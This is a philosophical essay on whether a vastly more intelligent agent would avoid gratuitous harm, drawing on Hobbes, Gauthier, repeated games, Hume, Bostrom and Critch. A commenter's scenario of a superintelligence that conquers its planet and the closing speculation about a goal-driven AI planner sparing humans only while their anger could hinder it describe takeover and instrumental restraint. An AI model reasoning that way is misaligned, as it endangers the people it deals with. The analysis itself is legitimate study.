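But Hobbes's reason for behaving well may not apply to an agent far more intelligent than everyone around it. Hobbes assumes that people are roughly equal, and says that those who think themselves wise hardly ever beat the rest by force. An agent that could reliably predict other people's mistakes could count on those mistakes after all. If it could also defend itself without allies, it would have little to fear from being thrown out of the group.

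### Gauthier's agreement

The philosopher David Gauthier developed Hobbes's idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, he starts with people who want to satisfy their own preferences and take no interest in anyone else's. These people face a prisoner's dilemma. They can all gain by cooperating, but each can gain more by cheating while the others keep their word. If they all cheat, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gauthier's solution is for people to become disposed to act morally towards anyone disposed to do the same. They can then trust each other and get the benefits of cooperation, which a known cheat would miss.

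The solution depends on people being able to tell cooperators from cheats. Gauthier thought they could do this better than chance, though not perfectly. Suppose that cheating a cooperator scores 5, mutual cooperation scores 3, mutual cheating scores 1 and being cheated scores 0. Half the population are cooperators, who cooperate only with people they take to be cooperators too. Two cooperators recognise each other with probability *p*, and a cheat fools a cooperator with probability *q*. Otherwise both sides cheat. On average, a cooperator then scores 1 + *p* − *q*/2 and a cheat scores 1 + 2*q*, so cooperators do better if *p* is more than 2.5 times *q*. If cooperators recognise each other 80% of the time, for example, they do better only if cheats fool them less than 32% of the time, and a very intelligent liar might fool them more often than that.

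In 2013 Gauthier revised his account of rationality to say that rational cooperators do not settle for an outcome if another would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Indifferent harm always fails this test, because sparing the victim would leave the agent no worse off. If Hume's walker treads on the stranger's toes when the pavement would have done just as well, the stranger is hurt and the walker gains nothing.

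Malicious harm is harder to rule out, because a sadist who has to stop loses his enjoyment. Gauthier's original theory excluded spite, envy and similar feelings from the bargain because, he argued, they make cooperation for mutual advantage impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such feelings are common, so a theory that excludes them applies to far fewer situations.

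Gauthier did not intend his new account to give anyone an extra motive. But a planner that cares only about its own results has no reason to choose an outcome because it is better for someone else. In this account, the norm against indifferent harm follows almost immediately from what Gauthier means by "rational", and an agent could be highly intelligent without being rational in that sense.

### When the same agents meet again

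People who expect to meet again can respond to what the other did last time, so they don't need to read each other's character. Suppose two agents play the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each threatens permanent retaliation. As long as neither harms the other, both get 3 at every meeting. If one exploits the other, it gets 5 that time, but from then on they harm each other and each get only 1.

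Let δ (delta) be the weight that an agent gives to the next meeting compared with the present one. δ is lower if the agent is impatient or if the two may never meet again. Lasting restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). Exploiting the other agent now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

If harming brings no gain, harming a restrained partner yields 3, the same as restraint. The threshold is then (3 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 0.

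| Weight on the next meeting | Value of lasting restraint | Value of harming for a gain of 2 | Value of harming for no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 3.03 | 5.01 | 3.01 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 6 |

An agent that gives the future any weight does better not to harm others for no gain, because any expected loss from retaliation, even if the retaliation is temporary, outweighs a gain of nothing. An agent that gives the future no weight is indifferent between doing such harm and refraining.

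Malicious agents are harder to deter because they enjoy the harm. Suppose a sadist gets an extra 0.1 whenever he hurts his partner, so he gets 3.1 from harming a restrained partner and 1.1 from mutual harm. His threshold is 0.1/2, or 0.05, so he will refrain unless he hardly cares about the future. If he gets an extra 1, the threshold is 0.5. If he gets an extra 2, he does as well under permanent mutual harm as under peace, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters him.

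The calculation shows that agents who already restrain themselves have reason to continue, but not that other agents would start. Mutual exploitation can be just as stable as mutual restraint, because if both agents in the original game always exploit each other, an agent that stopped alone would get 0 instead of 1.

Repeated dealings can even support a rule that requires cruelty. If a gang beats up any member who refuses to attack strangers, each member has a selfish reason to join the attacks. Most groups would do better with a rule against hurting their own members, so that rule is probably more common. But the rule that emerges also depends on what the group already punishes and who can change that.

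### Secret harm and fearsome reputations

Retaliation deters only if someone might find out who did the harm. Suppose δ is 0.9, so that lasting peace is worth 30 and a lasting feud 10. Getting caught would then lower the agent's payoff by 0.9 × (30 − 10), or 18. If the chance of getting caught is one in a million, the expected loss is 0.000018, which is tiny but still outweighs a gain of zero.

So secrecy makes no difference to gratuitous harm unless the agent is certain that nobody will ever find out. But avoiding harm often takes a little effort. If looking where he steps lowers the walker's payoff by even 0.001, a one-in-a-million risk of being found out will not make him look. The man with gout still gets hurt, although the harm is not strictly gratuitous because it saves the walker some effort.

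Some cruelty benefits the person who commits it because other people find out. A gang leader who beats up a harmless passer-by shows everyone how dangerous he is. The attack is more frightening if he had no reason for it, because people then can't stay safe just by not provoking him. If his frightened neighbours then hand over an extra 2, harming brings him 5 again and the threshold goes back up to 0.5. If they are too frightened ever to retaliate, concern for his future won't stop him.

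Such cruelty serves an aim, so the norm does not forbid it, although the passer-by may see no purpose in it. Hobbes's remark about revenge suggests that this kind of cruelty is a dangerous strategy among equals. It is safer for someone whose victims cannot join forces against him.

### Outsiders and the powerless

A group can enforce a strict rule against harming its own members and still let them harm everyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories like Gauthier's include people in the agreement only if they can contribute something or threaten to cause trouble. Critics object that this may exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. The philosophers Carole Pateman and Charles Mills have argued that some real social contracts were agreements among men to dominate women, or among white people to dominate everyone else. The children who thought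 that harming another group was wrong only if a rule forbade it made a similar distinction between members and outsiders.

Hume saw that the weak have no place in an agreement based on self-interest. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) discusses a passage in which Hume imagines creatures living among us that are rational, but so much weaker than us in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could own things only as long as we let them. In the repeated game, an agent that harmed such a creature would still get a payoff of 3 at every later meeting, just as if it had left the creature alone.

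Hume's own example was animals. He thought Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves as superior to American Indians as humans are to animals, and had abandoned all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them. Zagorac also mentions the philosopher Brian Barry's observation that humans could be the weaker creatures if they met a species with more advanced technology.

Zagorac argues that humanity, in Hume's sense of a disinterested concern for others, does not protect the weak well enough. People may feel for anyone who suffers, but they act mostly on behalf of those close to them. This is a serious problem when people profit from abusing the weak. It matters less for gratuitous harm, because even a faint preference for the victim's comfort is enough to prevent it. But the victim's safety then depends on the other party's feelings instead of on any bargain, and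 an agent without such feelings would have no reason to spare her.

A powerful agent might still hold back from harming others if it was unsure whether something more powerful was watching. In his notes *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom (2022) suggests that advanced civilisations, superintelligences or a divine being, which he calls the "cosmic host", may have settled on norms for the whole cosmos. He compares us to a worker who has to please a junior manager but also benefits from knowing what that manager's boss wants.

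Bostrom guesses that we should avoid harming anything the cosmic host is likely to care about. He suggests saving a bumblebee that has strayed into the house as a way of cooperating with "the great unknown". When harm brings no gain, a tiny chance that such an observer exists would be enough to make an agent refrain. But this reasoning works only if the agent thinks the observer is more likely to want the victim spared than hurt, so the agent needs some idea of what distant minds would agree on.

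### What distant civilisations would agree on

In 2026 the researcher Andrew Critch proposed a way to work out what such agents would agree on, using the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people can coordinate without communicating if one option stands out. Suppose two friends agree to meet in Paris tomorrow but lose contact before naming a place. Each tries to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is doing the same, and the Eiffel Tower is the obvious choice. Critch argues that if ten strangers were also trying to meet them, everyone would be more confident about the most popular answer, and so more willing to make the trip. But the obvious answer depends on who is trying to meet, and a reader who had lived in Paris for years replied that the square in front of Notre-Dame came to mind first.

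Critch then imagines a similar game about morality. The players come from every kind of successful civilisation and have no history in common. Each has to say whether stealing is good or bad, and each tries to give the answer that most of the others will give. Critch thinks they would say "bad", for these reasons:

1. The parts of any civilisation need reliable access to resources, much as the chemical processes in a cell must not disrupt each other too much.
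2. If everyone approved of stealing, every part would have to spend a great deal on guarding what it had.
3. The case against stealing is therefore short and general, while the case for it needs special assumptions.
4. Players who are trying to match each other's answers would notice this difference and expect others to notice it too.
5. They would therefore settle on "bad".

"Bad" here means only pro tanto wrong, so other considerations can outweigh it. Critch thinks the players would also call killing and lying bad. Norms against both are useful at every scale, from individuals to civilisations, and civilisations that follow them are more likely to survive and grow.

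A norm against harm for no gain seems even easier to agree on than one against stealing. A thief gains the goods, but gratuitous harm makes someone worse off and benefits nobody, except perhaps a sadist who enjoys it. If the players would agree to any norm, they would probably agree to one against such harm.

Critch separates recognising a norm from endorsing it and from adhering to it, and does not conclude that all these beings would behave well. In Critch's terms, a being recognises the norm if it knows which answer most players would give, endorses it if it tells itself or others that the norm is good, and adheres to it if it makes some effort to follow it. Critch describes communities where people asked to match their neighbours' answers would confidently have said that sex before marriage was bad, although most of them were having it.

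An agent that recognises a norm in this way has learned it, and one that adheres to it complies with it. But endorsing a norm, as Critch uses the word, is weaker than treating it as a reason for one's own conduct, because a hypocrite can endorse it too. An intelligent being could therefore use the Paris game to discover the norm without any sympathy, and possibly without ever meeting the people the norm protects. Critch adds some selfish reasons to follow such norms, including attracting partners and avoiding conflict, but agrees that beings can know a norm and ignore it.

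One commenter objected that a civilisation that happily steals from outsiders would find Critch's question unnatural and would split it in two, answering that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch replied that groups are themselves members of larger groups, so stealing between them does the same kind of damage on a larger scale. The commenter added that laws are harder to enforce between nations than between neighbours. Critch's reply is fair for groups that trade with each other or might go to war, but it is less convincing when one group is much stronger than the other.

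Another commenter described a civilisation of countless AI agents, all serving one central superintelligence that had conquered its planet. The centre would shut agents down and take back their resources whenever this was efficient, as programmers already do with AI coding agents. It would not ask permission, because that would waste time. Such a civilisation might approve of what we call stealing, or might never think of it as a moral matter. Critch answered that if the centre constantly takes what the agents produce, it may be better to think of them as parts of one large agent, in which case the taking would not be stealing.

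Even if Critch is right about that, the conqueror's treatment of other beings on its planet remains a problem. The conqueror has no equals to deal with, so it lacks the usual reasons to respect anyone's boundaries. It could still play the Paris game and correctly predict that most civilisations would say "bad". But the game samples civilisations, most of which presumably consist of many parties who need each other, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that grew up without such relationships.

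One commenter objected that people can coordinate on evil too. Under a dictator, people asked in the street how to treat a dissident might all call for his execution, because everyone knows this is the safe answer. Distant civilisations would find it harder to intimidate each other, though the commenter thought they might still manage it.

Critch was less sure what the players would say about beings with no power. One reader thought the players would approve of exploiting such beings. Critch guessed that they would reject unlimited exploitation, because any of them might lose power and would want some protection if that happened. This gives a strong agent a selfish reason to favour mercy, but only if it thinks that it could become weak and that its mercy now would make others more merciful to it later.

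### Whether reflection would bring minds together

Intelligent beings might also come to agree just by thinking hard about what they want. One writer's "convergent morality thesis" holds that a fair share of possible minds would want roughly the same things if they reflected for long enough, and that we would end up thinking those things good. The writer puts its probability at about 75%, up from 60% in a draft two years earlier, but says the figure is not robust.

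The main evidence comes from humans. People who reflect on a moral question often reach conclusions that their former selves would have found persuasive, and it seems sensible to give more weight to the views of intelligent people who have thought about a question for a long time. A sceptical reader replied that this evidence may show only that people share some assumptions and ways of arguing, or that they like to conform. Someone who starts with very different assumptions might reflect just as carefully and reach a different conclusion.

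The writer also asks how much of morality any society would work out and how much is specific to each species. A society that deeply values paperclips and one that deeply values staples might well both forbid stealing, because theft would get in the way of making either. But they would still disagree about which to make.

The writer gives a 40% chance that individual people would end up with significantly different values, a 15% chance that many people would agree with each other but not with other kinds of minds, and a 45% chance that people would reach a more universal morality, which some aliens would share. The 75% also allows for the possibility that minds with different starting values reach a shared goal by bargaining.

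The 15% seems too low. The writer thinks it would be an odd coincidence if human minds were similar enough to agree with each other but no other minds were similar enough to agree with them. But humans are all one species, and nearly all of them grew up depending on other people, so it would not be surprising if they agreed with each other but not with a mind that shared none of this.

The example of the two stationery societies supports a norm against gratuitous harm more strongly within each society than between them. The paperclip makers would protect each other because injured workers make fewer paperclips. They would have the same reason to protect a staple maker only if they traded with her or feared retaliation from her friends.

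### How people come to value the rule for itself

Retaliation, reputation and trade affect how much an agent loses by harming others, but not *w*, the weight it gives to the victim's welfare. Arguments from self-interest therefore support compliance with the norm more readily than endorsement of it.

Hobbes drew much the same distinction in *Of Other Laws of Nature*. He says that a man who avoids wrongdoing out of fear may be guiltless but is not just, because he is guided by "the apparent benefit of what he is to do". A just man would scorn to owe his comfort to fraud, and Hobbes thought this quality was rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related criticism of Gauthier by the philosopher Anita Superson. She argues that Gauthier answers someone who asks why he should be moral, but not someone who says that it is enough to act morally, whatever one's motives.

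Gauthier's cooperators come closer to endorsing the norm than someone who refrains from harm only out of fear. They keep their agreements even when they could profit by cheating, so they treat the agreement itself as a reason. But it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it later. A country may be safer if its enemies are sure it would retaliate against a nuclear attack, but after an attack, retaliating may do it no good. Gauthier thought that acting on a rational disposition was also rational, but many philosophers disagree. Even if he was right, his cooperators refrain from harm because of a bargain that benefits them, and that gives them no reason to spare anyone outside it.

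Bostrom describes how people might come to act from more than self-interest. They first learn to predict what will anger others, including the friends of anyone they harm. Groups then develop norms and punish people who break them, and powerful members have the most say in what the norms are. At this stage, a person might follow the norms only to stay out of trouble.

But if something reliably leads to rewards, people may come to value it for its own sake. Bostrom calls this "intrinsification". A miser may first want money for what it buys and end up loving the money itself. A girl who stops hitting her brother because her mother disapproves may later come to dislike hurting him, even when her mother isn't in the room. Bostrom adds that morality may require this change, since we think less of someone who behaves well only out of fear.

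The norm against gratuitous harm seems especially likely to become valued in this way. Keeping it usually wins approval and requires almost no sacrifice, so people seldom have a reason to regret it. But they win that approval mainly for sparing those their group cares about. Someone whose friends never minded what he did to outsiders might learn to value restraint only towards his friends. Bostrom mentions several ways norms could come to protect the weak as well. For instance, compassionate people might use their influence to help the weak, or part of an elite might offer the wider population protection in return for help against its rivals.

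Bostrom says that certain emotions, biases and other psychological tendencies help people internalise morality, and that psychopaths may lack them. Psychopaths might predict other people's reactions about as well as anyone and still not come to value the norm, so internalising it takes more than intelligence. A machine that learned from rewards might also internalise the norm, if the rewards shaped what it wanted as well as what it did. But a planner with a fixed goal could work out the consequences of each act as it arose, and would not need to value restraint for its own sake. It might predict human anger better than any human could, and spare people only while their anger could hinder it.
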